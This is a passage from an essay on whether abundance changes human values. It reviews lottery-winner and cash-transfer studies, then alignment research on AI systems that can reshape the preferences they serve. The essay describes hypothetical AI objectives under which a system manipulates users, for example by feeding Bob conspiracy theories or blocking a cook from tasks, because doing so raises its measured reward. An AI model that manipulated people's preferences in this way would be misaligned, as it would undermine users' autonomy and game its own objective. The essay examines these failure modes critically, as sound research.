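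*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) used a much larger sample of 3,362 Swedish lottery players, surveyed between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Together they had won $277 million after tax. Most had won less than $50,000 or nothing, and most of the study's evidence comes from comparing them with winners of $100,000 to $800,000. The letter that came with the questionnaire didn't mention lotteries, so that people wouldn't answer as lottery winners. The researchers also published their plan of analysis before seeing any answers, which stopped them from searching the data for a striking result.

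Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, used the same survey to study political attitudes and moral values. Both teams estimated

answer = *α* × (prize in units of $100,000) + (effect of the draw) + (effect of earlier characteristics) + error.

The term for the draw means that they compared people only with others whose prizes came from the same random process. *α* is then the effect of each $100,000, measured in standard deviations. The main results include:

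| Kind of outcome | What people reported | Effect of $100,000 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Satisfaction | Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Political attitudes | Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.044 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
| Political attitudes | Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.030 |
| Beliefs | Hard work brings success | −0.028 | −0.063 to 0.007 |
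| Basic values | Tolerance of morally disputed behaviour | 0.005 | −0.024 to 0.034 |

An interval that includes zero means that the survey couldn't distinguish the effect from no effect.

### Satisfaction

Each $100,000 won in the lottery raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small, but it didn't seem to fade over the years, contrary to what Brickman's readers would expect. Most of it came from people being happier with their finances. When Lindqvist and colleagues adjusted for financial satisfaction, the effect on life satisfaction fell by 73 percent.

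They found no clear effect on mental health. According to SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from the Swedish institute where Lindqvist works, the mental health questions covered anxiety, sleep, and whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems. Ana would care about the last two, because she likes being needed. But a lottery prize doesn't take away anyone's customers, so we can't conclude that she would feel just as important once machines made the tables.

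*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern over time in a large American trial. The trial gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent. People who received $1,000 a month reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second they were back at the level of the $50 group.

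The Americans may have got used to the money, or they may have started to worry about losing it. The participants in the two studies also had very different incomes and answered different questions. Results vary among poorer countries too. Cash grants cited by Lindqvist and colleagues improved well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, but not in Ecuador.

### Work and free time

In earlier research on Swedish lottery winners, Cesarini and colleagues found that people worked somewhat less for years after a win, whether they received the prize at once or in monthly payments. Brännlund and colleagues found that winners earned about $1,200 less from work in the year after a $100,000 prize, roughly 3 percent of the $35,000 or so a year that people in the survey had earned before their draws. The Swedish studies found little sign that winners changed occupation.

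The American recipients also worked one or two hours less a week, and the share of them in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points. Vivalt and colleagues had them record whole days in fifteen-minute steps on a phone app, and found that most of the extra time went to leisure. Recipients didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and they saw about as much of their friends and families as before. They spent clearly less time only with their bosses, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

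*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) also found only limited changes in who made decisions and who did which work in recipients' households.

Employment results from other American trials are more mixed. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomised pilots with published results and found that the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Most of these pilots were probably much less generous than the three-year trial, which paid recipients $36,000 each. Across all 122 pilots they counted, the average recipient got at most about $12,000 in total.

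None of this shows that people came to value work less. If Ana stopped working on Fridays after winning the lottery, she may have always wanted Fridays off and only then been able to afford them.

### Taxes and parties

Winning the lottery seems to affect people's political opinions when their own money is at stake. Sweden abolished its taxes on inheritances, wealth and homes between 2005 and 2008, and Brännlund and colleagues asked people whether to bring them back. Winners of large prizes were more opposed to all three, especially the wealth tax. Under the old rules, someone who won $100,000 could have owed up to $803 a year in wealth tax. But winners were no more opposed to redistribution in general, and their views on immigration and the environment didn't detectably change.

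The effect on tax opinions also seemed to fade as people spent their winnings. Brännlund and colleagues estimated that someone who had just won would move by 0.108 standard deviations per $100,000, more than twice the average effect. They got almost the same figure, 0.113, when they assumed that winners spend 5 percent of the prize each year and calculated the effect of the money left. The fading could be due to chance (p = 0.088), but if it is real, the winners probably cared less about protecting their money as it shrank, and had not acquired new values about property.

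An earlier American study by Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found much the same. The lottery winners became more hostile to the estate tax, but *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*, a blog post about the study, reports only weak evidence that they became less supportive of redistribution or more supportive of markets.

Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald reported a larger change in Britain, using annual interviews with several thousand people who had won something. The more people won, the more likely they were to move from left to right politically, and winners were more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Brännlund and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that Swedish winners moved towards right-wing parties, and they point out that the British effects are orders of magnitude larger than the usual political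 difference between richer and poorer people. If a modest prize really changed people's politics more than a lifetime of higher earnings does, we would need to explain why the rich aren't far more right-wing than they are.

*Does the accumulation of assets shape voting preferences?* (2025) also gives a reason to doubt the British result. It followed people in Britain for eleven years and found that those who gained assets were no more likely to support the Conservatives. Unlike lottery prizes, houses and savings don't go to people at random, but the finding fits the idea that owners and non-owners already differed before the owners acquired anything.

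The American cash trial found little political change. According to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, recipients didn't become more conservative about economics to the extent that comparisons of richer and poorer Americans would predict. They were also no more likely to vote. OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports in its *Key Findings* on political and social attitudes that recipients felt slightly warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also thought better of their state's governor, even though the governor had no role in the payments. OpenResearch suggests that people in a good mood may feel better about everyone.

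An AI that learned preferences by asking the newly rich about taxes would therefore need to avoid mistaking self-interest for a change in values. If Ana wins a fortune and turns against the wealth tax, she may have the same ideas about fairness as before but not want to apply them to herself now that she would have to pay. Under abundance, with little to tax, she might drop her objection.

### Moral values and the value of work

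The Swedish survey asked people how far they could justify seven kinds of disputed behaviour, to test whether people who can suddenly afford their vices find excuses for them. It found no sign that they do. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, the interval in the table implies that a $400,000 prize made people more tolerant by at most about 0.14 standard deviations. Adults' answers in the long panel studies typically moved about half that much in ten years, so the survey could have missed a real change, but a large prize probably didn't transform people's morals.

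Winners also trusted other people about as much as everyone else did. But a question about which behaviour is acceptable covers only a small part of what someone values. For example, Ana could come to love play and still disapprove of tax fraud as strongly as before.

In its cash trial, OpenResearch asked people how important work is for individuals and for society, using questions from the World Values Survey. The cash raised the average score by 2 percent, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on attitudes towards work. Recipients were also more likely to say that people should have to work to get Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. They valued work slightly more even though they worked slightly less, which is a good example of why we can't infer values from behaviour.

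The interviews suggest a reason. Some recipients who had no job when the payments began found one before the payments ended, and came to think more highly of work. They were proud to support themselves and credited their own effort. A woman called Kenzie used some of the money to train for an insurance licence. She said the programme had helped transform her life, but that her ex-husband would have wasted the same opportunity.

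Getting a job they wanted may have made work seem more important to people like Kenzie, and the money may only have helped them get it. They also had a motive to praise hard work, because they wanted to distinguish themselves from people who would misuse free money. That motive would be much weaker if nobody needed a job and everyone received the same income. The interviews help explain the 2 percent, but they don't show that richer people generally come to value work more.

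The Swedish winners, if anything, became less convinced that hard work brings success, although that change could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the American result, because a person, especially a recent lottery winner, can think that work matters a great deal and that luck decides who gets rich.

### One rich cabinetmaker and a rich town

These results give us some reason to doubt that extra money quickly changes what adults value, but much less reason to think that Ana would keep her values under material abundance. Even the Swedish prizes were modest compared with a lifetime's income. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, and $400,000 roughly matches the difference in pay between a nurse and a doctor, which we wouldn't expect to give a nurse a new purpose in life.

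The American payments were larger relative to what people had, but everyone knew they would stop after three years. In the final year, recipients did more to look for work. Someone who expects to need a job again has a good reason to keep thinking of herself as a worker, but Ana would not have that reason if tables were permanently free.

The people who received money also still lived among people who hadn't. If Ana alone wins the lottery, her neighbours still need tables and admire anyone who can make one. She can give up the customers she dislikes and keep the rest. If everyone becomes rich because machines do the work, she may lose all her customers at once. *On the UBI Paper*, a LessWrong post about the American trial, similarly argues that a study like this one tells us little about a world in which people can't gainfully work.

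Some of the satisfaction that lottery winners report may come from positional goods, such as a house with a view of the lake, which general abundance can't give to everyone. That share may not be large, since Brännlund and colleagues cite survey evidence that status matters little in how Swedish winners spend their money. It would still be a mistake to estimate the effect of enriching a whole town by multiplying the effect of one prize by the number of residents.

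The charity GiveDirectly has tried something closer to making a whole town richer. It promised every adult in some Kenyan villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. This deals with two of the problems, because the neighbours get the money too and it lasts much longer. After two years, people there worked about as much in total as people in other villages, but more of them worked for themselves instead of for wages. However, the payment covers only basic needs and the results concern how people work, so the trial can't show what they would care about if they didn't need to work.

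Money might change children's values more than adults', if people form their priorities early. The evidence is thin and concerns only political participation. Brännlund and colleagues found that the children of Swedish lottery winners were no more likely to vote as adults. They also cite a study of a Native American community that began sharing its casino profits, where children from poorer families later voted more, though their parents didn't. Voting doesn't directly measure values, and both groups of children grew up in countries where most adults still had to earn a living.

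The Swedish survey reached some people 22 years after they had won, a long follow-up for a study of this kind. After that long, Ana would be sixty-two, with more money than her neighbours, and would probably still be taking orders for tables.

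## Models and experiments in which an AI shapes the preferences it serves

Unlike a lottery prize, which stays the same whatever the winner comes to want, an AI that served Ana's preferences would keep learning what she wanted and acting on it. Much of what it did would affect what she wanted next. For example, she would have fewer reasons to care about joinery if it made tables for the whole town, and she would probably come to care more about cards if it found her good partners.

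### A target that moves when the AI acts

Suppose we give an AI the permanent goal of arranging the world according to human values, whatever those turn out to be. As the AI studies people to find out what they value, it soon learns that upbringing, friends, schools and entertainment all help form their values, and that it can affect all of these. An AI engineer who has written about this problem compares it to a self-driving car with a weather vane on the front, programmed to drive whichever way the vane points. The car's movement creates wind, so the vane's direction soon depends on the car.

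Gandhi refused the pill to protect his goal. An AI whose goal is to serve whatever preferences people have lacks this reason to leave their values alone, since changing them doesn't change its goal. Someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashion keeps that goal when fashions change. If she could also decide what was fashionable, she might pick something cheap that suited her. An AI could find it easier to satisfy people who love cards than people who want to be needed, which would give it a reason to make people love cards. Armstrong worried about this when he considered AIs that serve later preferences.

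The AI might lead people to a future they would have hated without ever deceiving anyone. A whole society could change as Gandhi did by taking the weaker pills, with a majority endorsing each change after careful thought, until its values had almost nothing in common with ours. Fashions have always changed people's tastes, but children also inherit tastes and feelings that fashion doesn't alter, and these tend to pull a society back. Genetic engineering could remove that protection. During a craze for blue cheese, for example, parents could give their children an inborn love of it, and the craze would outlast everyone who started it.

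We don't know how such a system would behave, because nobody has evidence from a society that could edit its own values. Values might settle down once people had fixed a few things they disliked about themselves. They might keep moving further in one direction, as when the members of a sect compete to be the most devout. They might also swing back and forth, or wander without ever returning. People who disagree about how worrying this is may simply expect different kinds of behaviour.

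Some readers of the engineer's argument replied that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem and wouldn't simply go along with each new set of wishes. But an AI that serves the wishes of the people alive at the time has no reason to prefer their great-grandparents' opinion of where they are heading, and building it to prefer that opinion would bring us closer to value lock-in.

### Giving the reward a subscript

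*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a mathematical version of the feedback problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Carroll and colleagues also imagine an assistant that has learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up perfectly happy with her burgers, which would have horrified the Alice who first asked for help.

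AI researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the AI receives a number called a reward. The AI tries to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that brings the largest total reward. A single, fixed reward function determines every reward.

In the version that Carroll and colleagues propose, the person is part of what changes. At time *t* the world is in state *s*ₜ and the person is in a cognitive state *θ*ₜ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action *a*ₜ affects both, and the model gives the probability of each possible next pair,

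*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Every cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ. This means that any version of the person can score any event, including events that happen before she becomes that version or after she stops being it. Ana at two hundred and forty has a score for what the AI did when she was forty, and Ana at forty has a score for what it will do in two centuries. Over *H* steps, the AI maximises

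*R*_θ(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*_θ(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … + *R*_θ(*s*_H₋₁, *a*_H₋₁, *s*_H),

and somebody has to say which *θ* goes in each term. *Initial reward* uses *θ*₀ throughout, so the person as she was at the start judges everything. *Real-time reward* uses *θ*ₜ, so she judges each moment as she is at that moment. *Final reward* uses *θ*_H, so she judges the whole course of events at the end. These are roughly three of the instructions we considered giving Ana's AI: fix her present preferences, follow them as they change, or defer to the later ones.

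### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest example, Bob starts out normal, and in each of two periods an AI can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which gives it four possible plans. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and later leaving him alone returns him to normal. Normal Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100.

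| The AI's plan | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave him alone, then show him theories | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Show him theories, then leave him alone | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Show him theories twice | −200 | 0 | 200 |

Under final reward, the AI should manipulate Bob, because by the end he will be glad of everything it did, including the first step, which he hated at the time. Initial and real-time reward both favour leaving him alone. But if there is a third period, real-time reward also favours manipulation, since showing him theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores only 30.

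Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The following table applies them to the two-period case.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each moment | Leaves him alone, but manipulates him if there are three periods or more |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Manipulates him |
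| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his preferences would have developed | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the version |
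| ParetoUD | Every version Bob could become | Leaves him alone |

The last objective allows a plan only if every version of Bob thinks it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Normal Bob prefers being left alone to anything else, so the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

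CEV is a form of privileged reward that treats the extrapolated person's scores as the correct ones. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this if the privileged scores are well chosen, but they doubt that anyone could put a real person into the ideal state and ask her. They also point out that two of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks use something close to real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often have people compare finished answers and train the model to produce the ones they prefer. This is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

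### Why protecting the initial preferences can go wrong

Initial reward looks rather safe in the table partly because Bob starts out normal. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, under this objective the AI should keep him one permanently, and if he somehow stopped believing the theories, it should make him believe them again. An AI of this kind would hold its users to whatever values they had when it learned them.

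Initial reward can even lead an AI to change the preferences it is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story about wanting to be a poet. In their version, Derek wants above all to write poetry, although it wouldn't make him happy, but he never starts on his own. An AI that serves this initial wish pushes him into it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further period at −10. The AI keeps pushing because it still serves his initial wish, which he no longer has. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

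If Ana at forty wants to be a cabinetmaker forever, the AI could similarly keep her working as one long after she had come to hate it, since it wouldn't need to preserve her love of the work.

An example based on the video game *Overcooked* shows the opposite danger. A person and a robot run a kitchen, where the person can put onions in pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and doing either task makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions has three times as many chances to enjoy herself. If she starts out liking plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block her from them until she gives up and comes to like handling onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop her from ever touching an onion, in case she comes to like it.

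Neither robot would look sinister to an observer. Ana's AI could act similarly by sending her fewer orders for tables and more invitations to play cards, or by making sure she never met anyone who played.

### Longer lives give manipulation longer to pay off

Making the AI plan only a short way ahead prevents manipulation that takes longer than that to carry out. It also prevents influence that makes the person much worse off at first and brings gains only slowly, as with Bob over two periods. But it doesn't prevent influence that brings immediate gains. A clickbait headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that plans only for today will choose it. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

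Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons have a serious drawback in a simple class of cases, where the person has only two possible reward functions and can't return to the first once it changes. If her average reward after the change would be higher than anything the AI could achieve without it, then changing her yields more real-time reward than leaving her unchanged whenever the horizon is long enough.

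This matters a great deal for people who live for centuries. Suppose that coaxing Ana away from her workshop would cause her 100 points of misery in the first year and make each later year 1 point better by her new standards. If she has forty years left, coaxing her loses 100 points and gains 39, so the AI leaves her alone. If she has two hundred years left, it loses 100 and gains 199, so the AI should start coaxing. Medicine that holds off ageing would therefore give an AI reason to use many kinds of manipulation that aren't worthwhile now.

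Real-time reward is hard to defend by saying that Bob would have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist below −100 if he really hated the idea, because both versions of Bob could exaggerate their scores without limit. If normal Bob lowers his score to −1,000, manipulation yields more total reward from the thirteenth period instead of the third, but the other Bob can raise his own scores to bring that point forward again. Pettigrew's weighted average of selves also depends on putting both selves' scores on one scale.

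### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and has been scrolling on her sofa for hours. Her AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her in the same way.

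Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, or would at least find her case harder. But an AI that has only the scores can't treat the two differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general formula for combining the scores will reliably give the right answer, even if a right answer exists. They accept that someone could expand the description to include whatever distinguishes the two cases, but doubt that anyone could do this for everything an AI might encounter.

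Ana's shift towards play could be like getting off the sofa or like being fed conspiracy theories. If we knew only that she scores the workshop at 10 now and would score it at 3 in two centuries, we couldn't tell which, because that depends on what happens in between.

These examples are tiny and use invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows every version of the person and how she changes from one to another, which nobody knows about Ana. In a real case, it might not even be clear what doing nothing would involve. Ana can give a low score to taking a pill that makes her love play, but the model's reward functions don't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. If she objects to how she changes, the model can represent that only indirectly.

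### Ammann on legitimate and illegitimate change

A theory of legitimate value change is supposed to supply what Bob's and Diana's numbers leave out. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, begins by arguing that values really do change and distinguishes three ways they can. In Ana's case, love of play could replace her love of work, she could come to love play as well as work, or she could refine what she already values, for instance by deciding that making a dull friend laugh is also a way of being useful. An AI that records only her hours at the bench would have trouble telling these changes apart.

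A change in a person's values counts as real only if those values could have developed differently. Otherwise they are only unfolding, as a seed grows into one particular kind of plant. Ammann's example is a child who can't bear violence. He might become a pacifist, or he might decide that a state with a monopoly on force is the best way to keep violence down. Both are sensible developments of what he felt as a child, and which one he reaches may depend on what he reads and whom he meets.

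Extrapolating a person's values is a problem when they could reasonably develop in more than one way. Suppose Ana's present values could grow into either a love of play or a deeper love of work. An AI that predicts one of these has chosen one of the people she could become, rather than discovered what she wanted all along.

Ammann mainly argues that people have limited minds and can't have opinions about everything in advance. Sooner or later they meet something they have never considered, and they can only have an attitude to it by forming a new one. One could reply that some deeper value was fixed all along, and that a man who learns to love poetry, for example, may simply have found another source of pleasure. Ammann accepts that some values are deeper and change less easily, but she denies that a person's mind already contains everything she will ever care about. Two centuries of material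 abundance would surely include plenty that Ana has never considered, so an AI told to keep her present preferences fixed would have to invent some of them.

People also change their values on purpose. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes someone who wants to enjoy fine food but can't yet see what is so good about it. He suspects there is something to appreciate, so he keeps trying the food in order to learn to appreciate it. Ana might have a similar reason for taking up the game that needs eighty years to learn. If the AI stopped her because she doesn't love the game yet, it would be protecting her from a change she was trying to make.

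In her account, whether a change is legitimate depends on how far the person determined it herself. An AI can cause illegitimate changes just by predicting what people will like and showing it to them, since they come to like what they see. It can also go wrong by making values too explicit, which can prevent legitimate changes. Suppose the AI asks Ana to rate each table for craftsmanship from 0 to 10, and she starts building tables that score well. She may stop wondering what good craftsmanship is, though wondering about it was how she used to improve.

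This does help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana is largely changing herself if she hired the trainer, knows what it is doing and can switch it off, whereas Bob isn't if he has no idea why his screen is full of conspiracy theories. But self-determination comes in degrees, and the account doesn't specify how much is enough. Ana's father, who praised nothing but work, did a lot to determine what she values at forty, and she had no say in it. A strict standard would count against many of the values an AI is supposed to protect, while a loose one might allow a clever AI to make every suggestion feel like Ana's own idea.

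### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the work of Carroll and colleagues. They object that an AI would do almost nothing if it were limited to plans that every version of a person approves of, and that it will influence people whatever it does. So they let the AI try to improve a person's life, using its best estimate of what would do so, within limits on how it changes her.

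They describe a person's preferences in layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and general values. They also separate her beliefs from her preferences, and the AI's actions from how it presents things. Presentation matters because people form some preferences while answering questions about them. More people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the two figures are equivalent. Similarly, Ana might say yes if the AI asked whether to keep the workshops, and no if it asked whether everyone should have to wait for their tables.

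The AI has to meet five conditions. It should avoid setting a person's layers of preference against each other. It should act in ways she would still endorse when she looks back from the end. It shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Taken alone, the condition about looking back would be as easy to satisfy as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses everything. Most of the protection has to come from the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran define the AI's influence at time *t* as the distance between the preferences it expects her to have under its plan and those it expects under some baseline plan:

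Δ(*t*) = *d*(expected *θ*ₜ under the AI's plan, expected *θ*ₜ under the baseline).

The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must stay below a budget *B*, and Δ(*t*) must stay below a maximum at every step. The paper describes the maximum as a limit on how quickly preferences may shift, but as written it limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline at any step, however slowly they got there. This helps guard against changes that look harmless individually, because many small steps can't take her preferences further from the baseline than one large step could.

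A lasting shift counts against the budget at every step, so even a small one adds up over a long life. With yearly steps, moving Ana by 0.1 for two hundred years uses 20 units, as much as moving her by 2 for ten years. A budget that seems generous for a year with a chatbot would rule out almost any lasting influence over two centuries.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal also depends on the baseline. They suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone whose preferences were already heading towards addiction or violence. They give no values for the limits and report no experiments. Their proposal is more permissive than requiring every version of Ana to approve, but someone still has to decide which of her possible futures to use as the baseline.

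It is also hard to say what Ana would have wanted without the AI. Chess programs have already changed how people think about chess, including people who never use one. If AI has made everything in her town cheap, imagining the next two centuries without AI means imagining a different town.

### Whether anyone could forecast the change

CEV also needs a forecast of how people's values would develop. The engineer with the weather vane argues that nobody could make one very far ahead. A culture is a huge system in which small accidents can have large effects, as they do in the weather. In such a system, a forecaster's errors grow roughly exponentially at first. If the initial error is *ε*, then after *t* years it is about

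*ε* × *e*^(*λt*),

where *λ* measures how quickly errors grow. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E*/*ε*).

If the AI's data become a thousand times more accurate, the time over which it can forecast grows by only ln(1000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*. If errors multiply by *e* (about 2.7) every five years, *λ* is 0.2 per year, and the AI can forecast about thirty-five years further ahead. To forecast two hundred years further ahead, it would need data about 2 × 10¹⁷ times more accurate.

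But nobody has measured *λ* for human values, or shown that a single number describes how they change. If errors took a century to multiply by *e*, the same thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by nearly 700 years, and the AI could tell Ana a good deal about herself at 240. The panel studies give some reason to think errors might grow slowly for one person, but they provide little evidence about whole societies whose technology keeps changing.

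The engineer has another argument that doesn't depend on *λ*. After superintelligent AI arrived, culture would depend partly on what AIs discovered and did. To predict culture in full, an AI would have to work out in advance what it and all the other AIs were going to think. If it could do that accurately and much faster than the AIs could think, people would use the faster method for the thinking itself.

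Someone can accept all this and still expect to predict broad tendencies. We can be fairly confident that July will be warmer than January in Ana's town fifty years from now, even though we can't say whether it will rain there on a particular day. Inglehart's link between a secure childhood and post-materialist priorities may be a similar pattern in values. An AI might predict that most people would work less in two hundred years, without knowing whether they would spend the extra free time on cards, gardening or building boats.

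The comparison with climate works best while the causes of the climate stay the same or change in ways we understand. We know that July will be warmer because we know about the Earth's orbit. Inglehart's pattern comes from societies in which people still had to earn a living and nobody could edit a child's tastes. If abundance and AI change what produces people's values, past averages may be a poor guide. Even a correct broad forecast might not help with the workshops, because "people will work less" could be true both of a town with no cabinetmakers and of one where Ana and six friends make chairs every morning for fun.

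The argument weakens CEV less than it seems to. Yudkowsky already wanted the AI to leave options open where the extrapolation diverged, and he didn't ask for an exact forecast. If human culture is chaotic, CEV should give fewer answers, but it would still be wrong to turn everyone into paperclips. The greater danger is an AI that runs one forecast in which Ana loves cards and treats that as what she wants.

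### Experiments on opinions, moods and behaviour

We have evidence that computer systems influence people. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what the site showed people shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. When researchers added simple automated agents that encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, the whole group cooperated more.

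These experiments concern moods, political attitudes and behaviour, which can change while people's values stay the same, as happened with some lottery winners. The same is true of many experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions, in conversation or while helping them write. An AI that persuades Ana to oppose a new road hasn't changed her values if she always cared about quiet and had only misjudged the traffic.

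In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when language models learn from what people write and people learn from the models. Suppose Ana is fairly sure that handmade tables last longer, and says so to a chatbot. The chatbot takes her opinion into account and later tells her the same thing. She counts this as independent support and becomes surer, although the chatbot's answer was based partly on her own opinion.

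In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps getting new evidence of her own, but the people talk only to the AI. The AI gives each person's view a weight of *λ*₁ relative to its own, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of *λ*₂. (These are unrelated to the *λ* for errors.) Confidence that goes from the people to the AI and back is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone ends up with the right answer. If it is more than 1, confidence grows faster than evidence comes in, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

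With a hundred people and one AI, this happens if both weights are a little above 0.1. In a town of three thousand, both need only be above about 0.018. The authors point out that people and AIs may give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. The model also leaves out people who check facts and AIs that have their own evidence, and it concerns a quantity with a correct value. There may be no correct answer about whether work is better than play, but people could still become certain of one for the same bad reason.

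Qiu and colleagues then simulated a hundred people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave the simulated people opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and had them consult an authority, played by the same model, that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, including whether a falling population is good for the young, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, they began on both sides and ended at about 0.9 after two hundred rounds. This is evidence of how a hundred copies of one model behave when told to trust an authority. Unlike real people, who argue with their relatives and notice when things break, the simulated people had no new evidence to consider.

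For evidence about real people, the study used 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. It removed nearly 98,000 that seemed to come from automated programs, identified the ideas people mentioned, and kept the 2.5 percent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. It then measured how varied these ideas were. If the feedback loop was real, variety should have started to fall faster when the site switched to a model version trained on newer human data.

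They could test three such switches, and on their main measure the trend in variety turned downwards at all three. The overall evidence is weaker. Over the full period, the moral, political and religious ideas became less varied among users of GPT-4 but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

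Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. Even if the models did cause the drops, the study measured what people typed to a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what they value. If Ana asked about the ethics of inheritance in March and only about dovetail joints in May, her messages would be less varied in this sense, though her opinions might not have changed.

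The experiments show AI systems and online platforms shifting opinions, moods and behaviour, and suggest that chatbots may narrow what people talk about. None shows that an AI has permanently changed what anyone cares about for its own sake. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence that this change can't happen, since the studies weren't designed to detect it and people have only been talking to capable chatbots for a few years.

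A better test would assign people at random. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies could do this with their own chatbots, or outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot tells some users and not others. As in the panel studies, researchers could interview everyone repeatedly, in this case before the experiment, at the end, and two years after switching the extension off. If the two groups still differed in what they thought worth caring about, and not just in what they believed about the world, the chatbot would probably have changed their values.

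## Proposals for when and how far to let preferences be revised

Whoever builds a very capable AI will have to decide how it treats changing values before anyone knows how much abundance would change them. Several writers have proposed ways to handle this, each of which fixes something at the start, even if only a rule about who decides later. The proposals differ in how much they fix, who may revise the rest, and what anyone can do if people's values go wrong.

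### Why the first choice might last

An institution meant to preserve its founders' values for millions of years needs a perfect record of them. As Forethought points out in *AGI and Lock-in*, it also needs staff to carry them out, and human staff have other goals, such as status, sex and survival. AI workers could instead do every task the institution depends on, and engineers could test them beforehand in simulated emergencies. This assumes that engineers have learned to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do.

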